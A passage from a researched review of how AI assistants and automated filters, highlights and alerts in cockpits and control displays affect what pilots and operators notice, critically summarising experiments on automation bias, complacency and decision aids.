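Companies have released products before such measurements were available. Jeppesen ForeFlight, whose flight-planning app many pilots use, launched ClearNOTAMs in July 2026. According to AVweb, it summarizes the coded notices in plain language and keeps the originals. Pilots can catch a faulty summary only if they check the original, but if they have to check every one, the summaries save little time. The company's chief executive has also discussed AI-generated briefings, which would give software more influence over what a pilot reads first.

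Stanford University and the US Air Force have tested an assistant for use after something goes wrong. It runs on an ordinary iPad and searches technical manuals and emergency procedures, so that pilots don't have to leaf through them. It supplies information only on request, and can still omit some if its search finds the wrong procedure or only part of the right one. FlightGlobal reports that 24 test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through evaluation scenarios with and without the assistant. The researchers tested cascading failures and other dangerous cases in a simulator. They wanted to measure workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults. The assistant's developer, the head of the Stanford laboratory, believes that getting the right information to pilots quickly could "significantly improve safety", but the researchers were still analysing the results when the article appeared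 in early 2026.

A European assistant, AIR-DA, covers more of the flight. Collins Aerospace developed it with Boeing, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested it on 21 commercial pilots in a simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from the European Commission's research-results service, describes three situations that each pilot flew once with the assistant and once without:

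- During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio exchanges and helped with the controllers' instructions and clearances.
- In cruise, it supported the pilots' situational awareness and decisions.
- Before landing, it helped them prepare for the arrival.

DLR tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload and situational awareness. These data are close to the evidence the field lacks, particularly if the eye tracking shows what pilots stopped looking at when they had the assistant's help. The team was still evaluating the data when the article was published. The work is partly meant to find out whether such an assistant could support flights with a single pilot at the controls, where no second person would notice an omission.

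Even less is public about two other systems. DLR's *IPAS assistance system supports pilots in the cockpit* describes an AI that analyses large volumes of relevant information and prepares it for decisions, but gives no evaluation. FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, is named after a procedure that many airlines teach (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). It is meant to organise information, compare options and point out uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition that September. Conference attendees voted for the winners, so a place in the final is no evidence that the system works in flight. Kairós promises that crews will be able to trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot will still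 make the decision.

Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, had four professional pilots try a scripted assistant that worked through an engine checklist on its own. It displayed a countdown before each action so that the pilot could stop it. The pilots disliked its spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask an important sound. The assistant did not use a language model, but speech from a language model could mask sounds in the same way.

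### When the assistant is wrong

Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025) describes a simulator experiment by Paul Robertson's company, Dynamic Object Language Labs, that compared a language model with the company's more restricted assistant, LISA. LISA continuously compares the state of the flight with a database of past accidents and near misses, and gives a short spoken or written prompt when it finds a match. If the airspeed sensors are blocked, for example, it might warn the pilot that the indicated speed is unreliable and advise establishing level flight.

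The company recruited 23 pilots, from private pilots to airline captains, and put them in scenarios based on two fatal accidents. Some had LISA, and the rest had an assistant built on a language model with extensive aviation knowledge, which they could question in ordinary speech.

In the first scenario, an engine malfunction during take-off, 80% of the pilots with LISA recognised the problem and avoided an accident, but none of those with the language model recognised it in time. In the second, a flight over high terrain, everyone with LISA landed safely, while 64% of the other group had a fatal accident in the simulator. Some of the language model's answers made things worse. For example, one answer was to use partial flaps for a take-off at high altitude, which is common practice but wrong for that aircraft.

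These figures come from an article promoting the developer's own research, and the experiment's design favours LISA. LISA gave warnings unasked, while the language model apparently depended on the pilot to ask the right question, so the experiment can't separate the quality of the information from its timing. The scenarios resembled two past accidents, and LISA's warnings come from a database of past accidents. If the database included those two, the test is weak evidence of how LISA would perform in new situations. The article describes no group that flew without an assistant, so it is unclear whether the language model was worse than no assistant. With 23 pilots divided between the two systems, 64% is only about seven people.

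The wrong advice on flaps is still important evidence because it doesn't depend on the comparison. A pilot who gets a fluent, specific answer has less reason to open the manual, so a single invented instruction can also keep the pilot from reading the correct one.

### Thirty-two pilots choose an airport

The most informative public experiment on these questions, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), used a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than a language model or a learned ranker. It studied diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport because of a fault, an ill passenger or a closure. The researchers built a tablet display with a map and a table of nearby airports, showing the runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. The display could also score each airport using a weighted sum of many criteria, in which an unmet criterion lowered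 the score more than a comfortably met one raised it. The researchers argue that with so many criteria, pilots would find the score about as hard to trace as a neural network's output.

The 32 professional pilots worked for four German airlines. Thirty were first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in a desktop simulator, and eight pilots used each of the four versions of the display. Yellow or red highlights in the table marked possible problems, such as a wet runway.

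| Version | In normal flight | After the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No display | Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No display | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | Table with highlights | Recommendations, with highlights | 3 of 8 |

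Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. This was meant to be good advice that would establish trust, and 30 pilots followed it. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred to stay in Europe, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. Almost everyone with the plain table made the same choice, so the software probably had little effect on the decision.

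The third scenario tested how pilots handled an omission in the system's data. Hamburg, the destination, closed after a power failure, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. But Hanover was filling up because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and the display had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything not in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room.

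Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin. None of those with recommendations alone did, and six went to Hanover without considering the traffic. The table lacked traffic data in all four versions, so missing data can't explain the difference between the groups. The groups seem to have differed in how much they considered information that wasn't on the screen. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had first set the recommendations aside to work out their own answer.

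The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from the raw counts. The difference between recommendations and the baseline has a one-sided p-value of 0.02, but Zhang and colleagues made three such comparisons, and a simple correction for multiple comparisons raises it to about 0.06. They estimated that recommendations made the error six times as likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The increases for the other two versions could easily be due to chance. Airline crews also work in pairs, and a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic.

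Highlights alone also seem to have steered some pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the same condition with a brief comment or did not mention it. Several who saw it in red said it was harmless but still found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. This may be why half of the continuous-support group chose Hanover without a recommendation.

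The effect on decision speed depended on the situation. After the engine failure, pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, and pilots with the combined version 119 seconds faster. Pilots with recommendations alone were 85 seconds faster, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, which was also not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that pilots who had watched the table in normal flight already had a plan, which a matching recommendation confirmed, while pilots without that preparation had to check the recommendation first. When Hamburg closed and there was no time pressure, decision speed did not differ between the versions.

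In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. Even the plain table provided this overview. Six found the amount of information overwhelming. Fourteen said that the recommendations and ranking helped them focus on good options, and 14 said that the highlights helped them spot problems. Some wanted more filtering, and suggested hiding very poor airports or showing only unusual weather. One pilot complained that reporting a visibility of 10,000 metres or more was redundant.

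But many of the pilots also worried about being steered. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or saw no use for them. Some felt that an immediate answer took the decision away from them. One who had used continuous support said "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". All of the pilots accepted the highlights, despite the effect of the red marks in the third scenario. Pilots' preferences therefore don't reliably show which kind of help will bias them.

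Only a few of the pilots asked how the system weighted its criteria, but 17 wanted to know what it took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Some suggested that it show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided, much as a captain may hold back an opinion so that the first officer can give an independent one. Another pilot asked for an empty column in the table, to fill in by hand with anything the system had left out. In the third scenario, a pilot could have used that column to note the traffic at Hanover.

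## What pilots notice when items are hidden, dimmed or highlighted

In the diversion experiment, a red mark made pilots dwell on a slightly wet runway that other pilots had dismissed. A mark like this draws attention to one item and may draw it away from others. Researchers have measured both effects more directly, but mostly outside the cockpit, with naval operators, soldiers, students and air traffic controllers. Their results help predict what pilots will notice, although pilots also have to fly while they look at the display.

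### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

*Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) describes a realistic simulation of naval air defence with 27 experienced US Navy users. They watched a map crowded with aircraft symbols and responded to the aircraft that threatened friendly forces. In one version of the display, an algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The researchers compared this version with one that dimmed nothing.

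Dimming made responses to threatening aircraft 25% more timely, and it helped most with threats further from the centre of the display. Clutter may explain why. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment by Rohaly and Karsh in which heavy clutter shrank the area people could take in at a glance from 30 degrees to 10 degrees or less.

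The Navy users spot-checked the algorithm's ratings, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

This is good evidence that dimming can help experts without replacing their judgment. But monitoring the map was these users' main job, whereas a pilot in the final turn before landing has much less time to check dim symbols. Every aircraft also stayed on the map, so the result does not show what would happen if an algorithm removed the less threatening ones.

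### Why average speed can hide omissions

A simple model of visual search shows why faster responses do not prove that a selector is safe. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use it to predict how long people take to find one object among many similar ones. If people inspect the objects one at a time, they find the target on average after checking half of them, so

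search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect each one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond.

The model can also cover dimming. Suppose a map shows 40 aircraft besides the threat, each takes half a second to inspect, and a is two seconds. The selector dims 30 of the 40, and the user checks all the bright symbols before the dim ones.

| Display | Average time to find the threat |
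|---|---|
| No dimming | 2 + (40 × 0.5)/2 = 12 seconds |
| Dimming, with the threat bright | 2 + (10 × 0.5)/2 = 4.5 seconds |
| Dimming, with the threat dimmed by mistake | 2 + (10 × 0.5) + (30 × 0.5)/2 = 14.5 seconds |

If the selector keeps 90% of threats bright, the average response time falls from 12 seconds to 5.5. A poor selector that keeps only 30% of them bright would still lower the average to 11.5 seconds, but the user would take longer to find the dimmed 70%. An evaluator who reports only the average would count both selectors as improvements.

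The example also assumes that users go on to search the dim symbols. If they stop after the bright ones, or if the selector has removed the rest, they won't find the threat it failed to highlight. Evaluators therefore need to report results separately for items that the selector wrongly dimmed or hid.

### Cues that draw attention from something more important

Yeh and colleagues tested the opposite treatment, a display that highlights one item and leaves the others unchanged. Their 16 participants, eight military personnel and eight civilians, sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected around them. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which superimposes symbols on the wearer's view.

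The participants searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on the simulated display pointed towards every tank and half the mines, and a frame appeared once the target came into view. The soldiers never had a cue. In 10% of trials, the scene also contained an uncued nuclear device. It had a higher contrast with the background, and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took precedence over the other targets.

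Cues helped participants find the expected targets, but they were more likely to miss the nuclear device when the other target in the scene was cued. Participants detected expected targets more readily than unexpected ones, regardless of priority. So neither the instruction nor the stronger contrast fully prevented them from missing the nuclear device, the most important item.

Part of this effect may have occurred because participants reported only one object in each trial, so a cue that led them quickly to a tank could end the search before they came across the device. This limits what the experiment can show about attention, but pilots may also stop looking for other aircraft once they find the one a display has highlighted.

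In her dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that people detected unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they could not depend on the cues and kept searching. Making a selector more accurate could therefore leave pilots less likely to notice the items it still misses.

### When the highlighted item is wrong

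Warden and colleagues measured how different cues affect people's checking. They asked 56 psychology students to find one of 48 similar objects, built from coloured toy blocks, in a real room. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched while wearing an augmented-reality headset. Depending on the trial, the headset showed an arrow to the target, a small map with the target marked, a picture of the target, or no cue.

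For half the students, the cue was wrong in 17% of the trials. In those trials, the arrow pointed to a similar object, the true target was absent from the room, and the correct response was to report it missing. The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable.

The students were right 89% of the time when the arrow was correct, about 65% with no cue, and only 13% when the arrow was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell less, from 80% when it was correct to 43% when it was wrong. (The paper also gives 57% for the last figure, but 43% fits its reported error rate of about 60%.) Each kind of cue was wrong in only two trials per student, so 13% represents about seven correct responses out of 56. The difference between the arrow and the picture was still large and statistically significant.

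The picture probably helped because it let the students compare the object with the target directly, while with the arrow they had to rely on memory. But they searched more slowly with the picture than with no cue, so it would be a poor choice for an urgent alert. Students who accepted a wrong arrow took 11 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected it took about 41 seconds, which is longer than pilots usually have to check a collision alert.

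The participants were students who faced no danger and did not have to fly. Airline pilots have far more practice at cross-checking but also more competing tasks, so the percentages are poor predictors of their error rates. The comparison between cues is more useful because it suggests that pilots will check a highlighted item more carefully if the display keeps the evidence for it in view.

### Head-up displays and attentional tunnelling

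Attentional tunnelling occurs when one source of information holds a person's attention for so long that they miss other important events. Designers of head-up displays have worried about this for decades. These displays save pilots from looking down at the instruments, but they also place symbols over the scene pilots need to watch.

The effect depends partly on whether the symbols are conformal, meaning they line up with real objects outside, as when a runway outline is drawn over the actual runway. In an experiment by Wickens and Long, reviewed by Yeh and colleagues, pilots followed a set path through cloud until they could see the runway, then landed. They controlled the aircraft best with conformal symbols, especially on a head-up display when the runway was visible. With non-conformal symbols, the extra clutter on the head-up display offset the benefit of not looking down. Martin-Emerson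 and Wickens found that errors in following the path grew as visibility fell with non-conformal symbols, but not with conformal ones.

Those experiments measured how well pilots followed guidance that was on the display. A meta-analysis that Warden and colleagues cite also examined outside events that the display did not depict, and found that conformal head-up displays made people worse at detecting them. For example, a pilot landing with an outline drawn around the runway might be more likely to miss another aircraft taxiing onto it.

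The helmet experiment partly conflicts with this finding. Its participants detected the nuclear device more often when the cues lined up with the terrain than when they stayed in a fixed place on the display. The fixed arrow may have kept people's eyes on the display, while the moving one directed them into the scene. Conformal symbols may therefore reduce tunnelling on the display but still draw attention to the objects they mark, so designers cannot assume that lining symbols up with the world solves the problem.

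### Filtering flights for air traffic controllers

Researchers chose the targets in the cueing experiments, but designers of most real displays first have to establish which items are relevant. In *Determining Flight Complexity and Relevance*, Kumbhar, Lyu and Borst of Delft University of Technology did this for air traffic controllers, who must consider nearby traffic before they tell a flight to climb or turn. When a controller selects a flight, the Delft filter lists the other flights that could interact with it.

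The filter first checks whether two flights will use overlapping altitudes, then whether their paths come close, and then whether both flights will be there at the same time. One version projects each flight's path from its current heading and speed for up to 11 minutes. Another follows the planned routes. A combined version lists a flight if either method finds it.

The researchers compared all three with the judgments of five professional controllers from the Maastricht control centre. Each controller had marked the flights relevant to a chosen flight in 36 still images of real traffic. The table restates the results per 100 flights that the controllers marked.

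| Version | Relevant flights listed | Relevant flights missed | Extra flights listed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current heading and speed | 65 | 35 | 4 | 87.4% |
| Planned route | 89 | 11 | 26 | 87.8% |
| Combined | 90 | 10 | 27 | 88.2% |

The three filters have almost the same overall accuracy, although one misses more than a third of the relevant flights and another only a tenth. Most flights in each image were irrelevant, so a filter can score well by leaving them out. Kumbhar and colleagues preferred the combined version because they considered finding every relevant flight more important than avoiding a few extra ones.

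Even a recall of 90% is probably optimistic. The researchers tested the filter against the same controllers' judgments they had used to set its limits. The images showed no emergencies or losses of separation, and the filter did not allow for wind or late responses by pilots. Most importantly, the controllers never used the filter on a live display, so the study measures how often its selections matched experts' judgments of relevance, but not whether fading the other flights would help controllers or cause them to overlook one.

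### Can designers decide relevance in advance?

More fundamentally, traffic is hard to filter because a flight can become relevant when nothing about it has changed. A flight 2,000 feet above another may be irrelevant while both stay level, but it becomes relevant as soon as the controller considers a climb for the lower one.

Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) make the general argument in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that the meaning of data depends on the other data around it, on what has happened and could happen next, and on the observer's goals and expectations. If so, no item has a fixed importance that designers can write into a filter. A filter that decides in advance which items to discard will eventually discard one that a new situation makes important. Software that judges importance as events unfold has the same weakness, because its model of the situation is also incomplete.

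They therefore object to defining data overload simply as too much data on the screen. In their view, designers should organise data around the structure of the work, so that people can see how items relate and shift their attention when something unexpected happens. Qantas Flight 32, whose crew had to work out for themselves what still functioned, supports part of this argument. Mosier and colleagues point out that ECAM could not assess the wider situation and adapt its procedures to it.

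One argument for filtering is that a cockpit screen cannot show every sensor reading at a legible size. Even without a filter, items in the largest type or the best position stand out. If designers don't choose deliberately what to show and emphasise, layout and chance will determine it. Designers can also predict some situations, such as a minor pump fault late in the take-off roll.

The context argument is a strong objection to removing items without a trace, particularly in unusual situations, but a weaker objection to ordering or dimming them, because the crew can still reach an item when its importance changes. The Navy experiment also shows that an imperfect estimate of relevance can be useful to experts who can check it. A sensible rule is therefore to let the selector act more strongly where engineers understand the situation well, and to make its choices easier to reverse where they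 do not.

### Dimming instead of removing

Dimming has the best evidence from experienced professionals of any way to limit the harm from a filter's wrong choice. A dimmed symbol keeps its place, so a user can check it with a glance. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a related comparison of medium and high cut-offs for the dimming algorithm, which determine how many symbols stay bright.

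No experiment described above compared dimming directly with removal, so the idea that dimming makes a wrongly filtered item easier to recover is an inference. A faint symbol may also be impossible to see in bright sunlight, and a dimmed item still takes up space. Dimming suits maps and traffic displays better than a list of 40 notices, where the reader would still have to scroll past every faint line.

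According to Kumbhar and colleagues, a European project called PROSA proposes fading flights on controllers' screens while they are safely separated from the rest. The display would restore a flight if it lost that separation or if the controller gave an instruction involving it. This accounts for changes in relevance caused by the user's own actions, provided the software detects them.

### Counts and quick access

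When a display must remove items, it can show how many are hidden. The FAA already recommends something similar for alert lists that are too long for the screen. With a line such as "6 notices hidden, 2 about runways", a crew would know that the list is incomplete and have a reason to open the rest. None of the experiments above tested such a count. The count might help most when it changes, because pilots could learn to ignore a message that is always there.

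A count of hidden items is of little use if the items are hard to reach. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, provide indirect evidence that quick access helps. In their simplified naval task, undergraduates watched a map with either 13 or 40 aircraft and looked for threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. Some had a separate table of changes. Others had a table linked to the map, so that selecting a change highlighted the aircraft, and selecting an aircraft highlighted its changes.

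The separate table improved performance, but the students still had to match each entry to a symbol on the map. On the crowded map, students with the linked table identified changes 80% faster than those with the plain map. The linked table could also sort changes by type or aircraft, so the link may not explain the whole benefit. The result still supports using a control that takes a pilot directly from "6 hidden" to the relevant items rather than one that opens a long menu.

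### Who controls the filter

Pilots who hide items themselves know they have done so, but Dudfield, Hardiman and Selcon (cited by Yeh and colleagues) warn against relying on manual control when workload is heavy. Automatic changes avoid this work but can surprise the user. Kumbhar and colleagues worry that air traffic controllers will understand and trust a display less if it fades flights without their input.

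Their own filter is a compromise, because it runs only when the controller selects a flight, and the software then does the comparisons. This could suit a pilot planning a diversion, but it would not work for alerts about something the pilot does not suspect. The automation has to act first when a danger is sudden, and the pilot could then undo the change with a control that restores the full display. Pilots accepted automatic changes in the trial of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, but no experiment here compared manual and automatic filtering on the same task, so the best division of control remains a matter of judgment.

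### Marking what has changed

People are bad at noticing changes on a display, especially after looking away. In Smallman and St. John's first experiment, students who used the plain map correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, since their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task.

In a second experiment, the researchers interrupted the students and then tested several ways of helping them catch up, including an instant replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

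| Display after an interruption | Significant changes detected |
|---|---|
| Plain map | 60% |
| Replay without marks | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% |
| Table of changes linked to the map | 100% |

The replay alone did not help, although the students could start it at any time and it showed every movement again. They needed the software to point out the changes and keep a record of them. The form of the marking also mattered. In the first experiment, adding red circles around changed aircraft brought no improvement over the separate table. The researchers had predicted that the circles would clutter the map, and they all looked the same whatever had happened.

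These are the largest measured benefits of any remedy here, but the participants were undergraduates and the tool's own developers tested it. The researchers studied only how to present significant changes, not how to detect them. A score of 100% therefore depends on software that has already found every significant change. If a learned selector missed one, the table would omit it too.

The table recorded changes in the aircraft's behaviour, but a cockpit log would also need to record changes made by the selector. A traffic symbol might vanish because the other aircraft has landed, its signal has failed or the selector has filtered it out as irrelevant. All three look the same to a pilot glancing back at the map. A short, linked list of recent removals, with the reason for each, would distinguish them. A log of every minor adjustment would recreate the clutter that the selector was meant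 to remove.

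## Whether pilots check for what the automation left out

A count of hidden items or a log of recent removals helps only pilots who look at it, and pilots have little reason to look if the filter has nearly always been right. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied what people miss when an automated aid is usually reliable. Most of their experiments used aids that announce faults or recommend actions, so how far each result applies to filtering depends on what the aid did.

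### Where attention goes when an aid is usually right

Researchers use two overlapping terms for relying too much on automation. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. Automation bias means using an automated cue in place of one's own search. Mosier and colleagues describe two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong alert or recommendation without checking it. When the automation leaves out an item, the pilot makes an omission error only if they don't find the item some other way.

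Complacency depends partly on what else a person has to do. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were more likely to overlook failures of an automated system when they had several tasks and the system was consistently reliable. They did better when monitoring was their only task, or when reliability was lower or varied. Moving the automated task closer to the centre of view did not eliminate the errors, so poor placement does not fully explain them. People seem to check a display less often when it is almost always right because they expect to learn little from it.

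Checking less can be a sensible choice. Moray and colleagues argued in 2000 that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. To put this in symbols, let q be the probability that a needed item is missing, B the harm that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of looking, including the attention it takes from other tasks. Checking is worthwhile when

q × B > c

If an item is missing once in 10,000 checks, checking is justified only if finding the omission is worth more than 10,000 times the effort of a check. Mosier and colleagues point out that pilots who reasoned this way would almost never monitor extremely reliable aircraft automation.

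The calculation also assumes that pilots know q, but they see only the omissions they catch. Suppose a selector omits a needed item on 2% of flights. A pilot whose own checks catch half of these omissions finds one every 100 flights. If the pilot relaxes and catches only one in 20, that falls to one every 1,000 flights. The selector has not improved, but it now looks ten times as reliable to the pilot, which seems to justify checking even less. A false alert does not have this effect, because a pilot who investigates it finds out that it was false.

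### When a monitoring aid stays silent

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an aid fails to announce. In the experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and named the right button. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. All the students could see the map and gauges, which were always correct.

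| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, out of the 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall but missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

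Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors well. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could fail, and on average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still let it direct their attention, so a general warning that a filter may miss things is unlikely to be enough to make pilots check.

Oddly, unaided students noticed 97% of the six test events but got only 82% of the 88 ordinary ones right. The scoring may explain much of this, because Skitka counted any response to the six events, even a wrong one, as noticing them. Skitka scored both groups the same way, so the scoring does not explain the difference between them. The participants were students pressing buttons, but Mosier and colleagues cite similar findings from professionals. Pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions, and air traffic controllers fewer conflicts, with automated support than when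 they did the task themselves.

Skitka's figures also show how an aid can raise the average score and still be a bad bargain. On events it announced correctly, the aid improved the students' success rate by 12.7 percentage points. On events it missed, it lowered the rate by 37.7 points. If q is the share of events it misses, and the wrong instructions are set aside, the aid raises the average as long as

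(1 − q) × 12.7 > q × 37.7

This holds until q reaches about 25%. But if a missed event does ten times as much harm when the aid is silent, because silence is more likely in unusual situations, the limit falls to about 3%. The aid in the experiment was silent for 6% of events, so it would do more harm than good. (The calculation assumes that people's behaviour stays the same as q changes, which is unlikely over a wide range.)

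### A false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits in flight scenarios where they could make both omission and commission errors. In one event, EICAS displayed an engine fire message that no other cockpit indicator supported, and every pilot shut down the engine, although it was working.

Obeying the message may be reasonable, since an engine fire is dangerous, an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, and pilots train to treat a fire warning as real. It is more troubling that the pilots tended to recall seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there, which the researchers called "phantom memory". This effect appeared again in a 2001 study that included two-person crews. Two crews in that study left the engine running and available, and both knew that no other indicator had confirmed the fire.

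Some people who follow a wrong alert never look at the evidence that contradicts it. Others look at it without taking it in, and some may notice the contradiction but follow the alert anyway. Manzey and colleagues found in 2008 that people who avoided this mistake, known as a commission error, had spent longer looking at the contradicting information than those who made it. Sarter and colleagues found that pilots could look directly at the autopilot's mode indicator and still not grasp that the mode had changed. Keeping the original data on the screen therefore lets pilots check the automation but does not ensure that they will catch its errors.

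Pilots may check automation more when they feel accountable for how they use it. In the 1998 experiment, pilots who felt more accountable were more likely to compare the automation with other indicators, and they made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful pilots are more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

### An icing aid that was wrong 30% of the time

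Ice on the wings or tail can cause an aircraft to stall, and pilots often cannot see where the ice is. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, though they cannot always see the tail. Bragg's team was developing a system that would use a neural network to estimate how badly ice was affecting the aircraft.

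Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two ways of presenting an automated estimate of where ice had formed on an aircraft. A status display showed the estimated location and left the response to the pilot, while a command display recommended a response. Nine pilots used each display, and another nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a motion simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that pilots would feel in the airframe or the controls, which gave them some evidence of the problem independent of the display.

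The information was correct 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues report the stall rates for both displays combined:

- without an aid, 30%;
- with correct information, 18%;
- with incorrect information, 89%.

The location of the ice matters because lowering the nose, the usual recovery from a wing stall, can make a tailplane stall worse. A pilot who believed a wrong display could therefore make a recoverable problem much more dangerous.

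If these rates applied to every icing encounter, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39% of encounters, compared with 30% without an aid. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

Wrong information hurt pilots' performance especially on the command display and in less familiar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues concluded that commands may suit problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. A status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. But when the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either display than without one, so leaving the decision to the pilot did not remove the danger.

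### The reliability below which an aid does harm

A diagnostic aid can be wrong so often that people do better without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts this threshold at a reliability of about 0.75, and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. Above the threshold, when an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the person usually does better with it than alone, but not as well as if they always followed it.

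The threshold is equivalent to a d′ of 1.35. This measure describes how well a detector can tell a fault from normal variation. It is the distance between the average signal with a fault and the average signal without one, in standard deviations of the noise. If faults are present half the time and the detector favours neither kind of error,

accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.675) ≈ 0.75

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

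Designers cannot apply this threshold directly to a filter, because a filter, like the one for air traffic controllers, can reach high accuracy by leaving out most items. The icing result also suggests that the threshold varies with the harm a wrong answer causes. A designer would need to measure how pilots perform when the specific filter is right and when it is wrong, then weight the results by how often each occurs.

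### Misses and false alerts change behaviour differently

The kind of error an aid usually makes affects how people later respond to it. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting on an alert, from *reliance*, assuming all is well when there is no alert. Mosier and colleagues review experiments by Dixon and Wickens in which people flew simulated drones and used an imperfect aid to detect system failures.

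| The aid's usual error | When the aid is silent | When the aid gives an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | People watch the gauges more and neglect other tasks | They respond quickly, apparently without checking |
| False alerts | People trust the silence | They begin to ignore alerts, including real ones |

How people interpret an alert also affects whether it counts as false. Lees and Lee found in 2007 that false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but both rose when people saw an alarm as unnecessary because the automation had rated the situation as more hazardous than they did. Unnecessary alerts that pilots understand may therefore damage trust and compliance less than alerts with no visible cause.

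Engineers often tune a selector to reduce nuisance alerts. If that increases misses, it replaces errors that pilots can see with errors that they usually can't. In the drone experiments, people came to know about the misses and so watched the gauges more closely. This protected them but used up attention that the aid was meant to save. An airline crew that never discovers the misses has no reason to adapt, so it may trust the alerts and also assume that nothing is wrong when there are none.

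### Degree of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a task an aid takes over. It rises when the aid handles later stages of the task or does more within a stage.

| Stage | What the automation does | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Selects, filters or highlights information | A display that dims distant traffic |
| Integrating | Combines information into an assessment | The icing status display |
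| Deciding | Recommends or chooses an action | The icing command display |
| Acting | Carries out the action | An autopilot |

According to the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend this idea, which they had tested in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Many of the experiments did not report the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis compared rankings instead, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. To calculate it without ties, take every pair of conditions and count those in which more automation goes with a higher score (C) and those in which it goes with a lower one (D). Then

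τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

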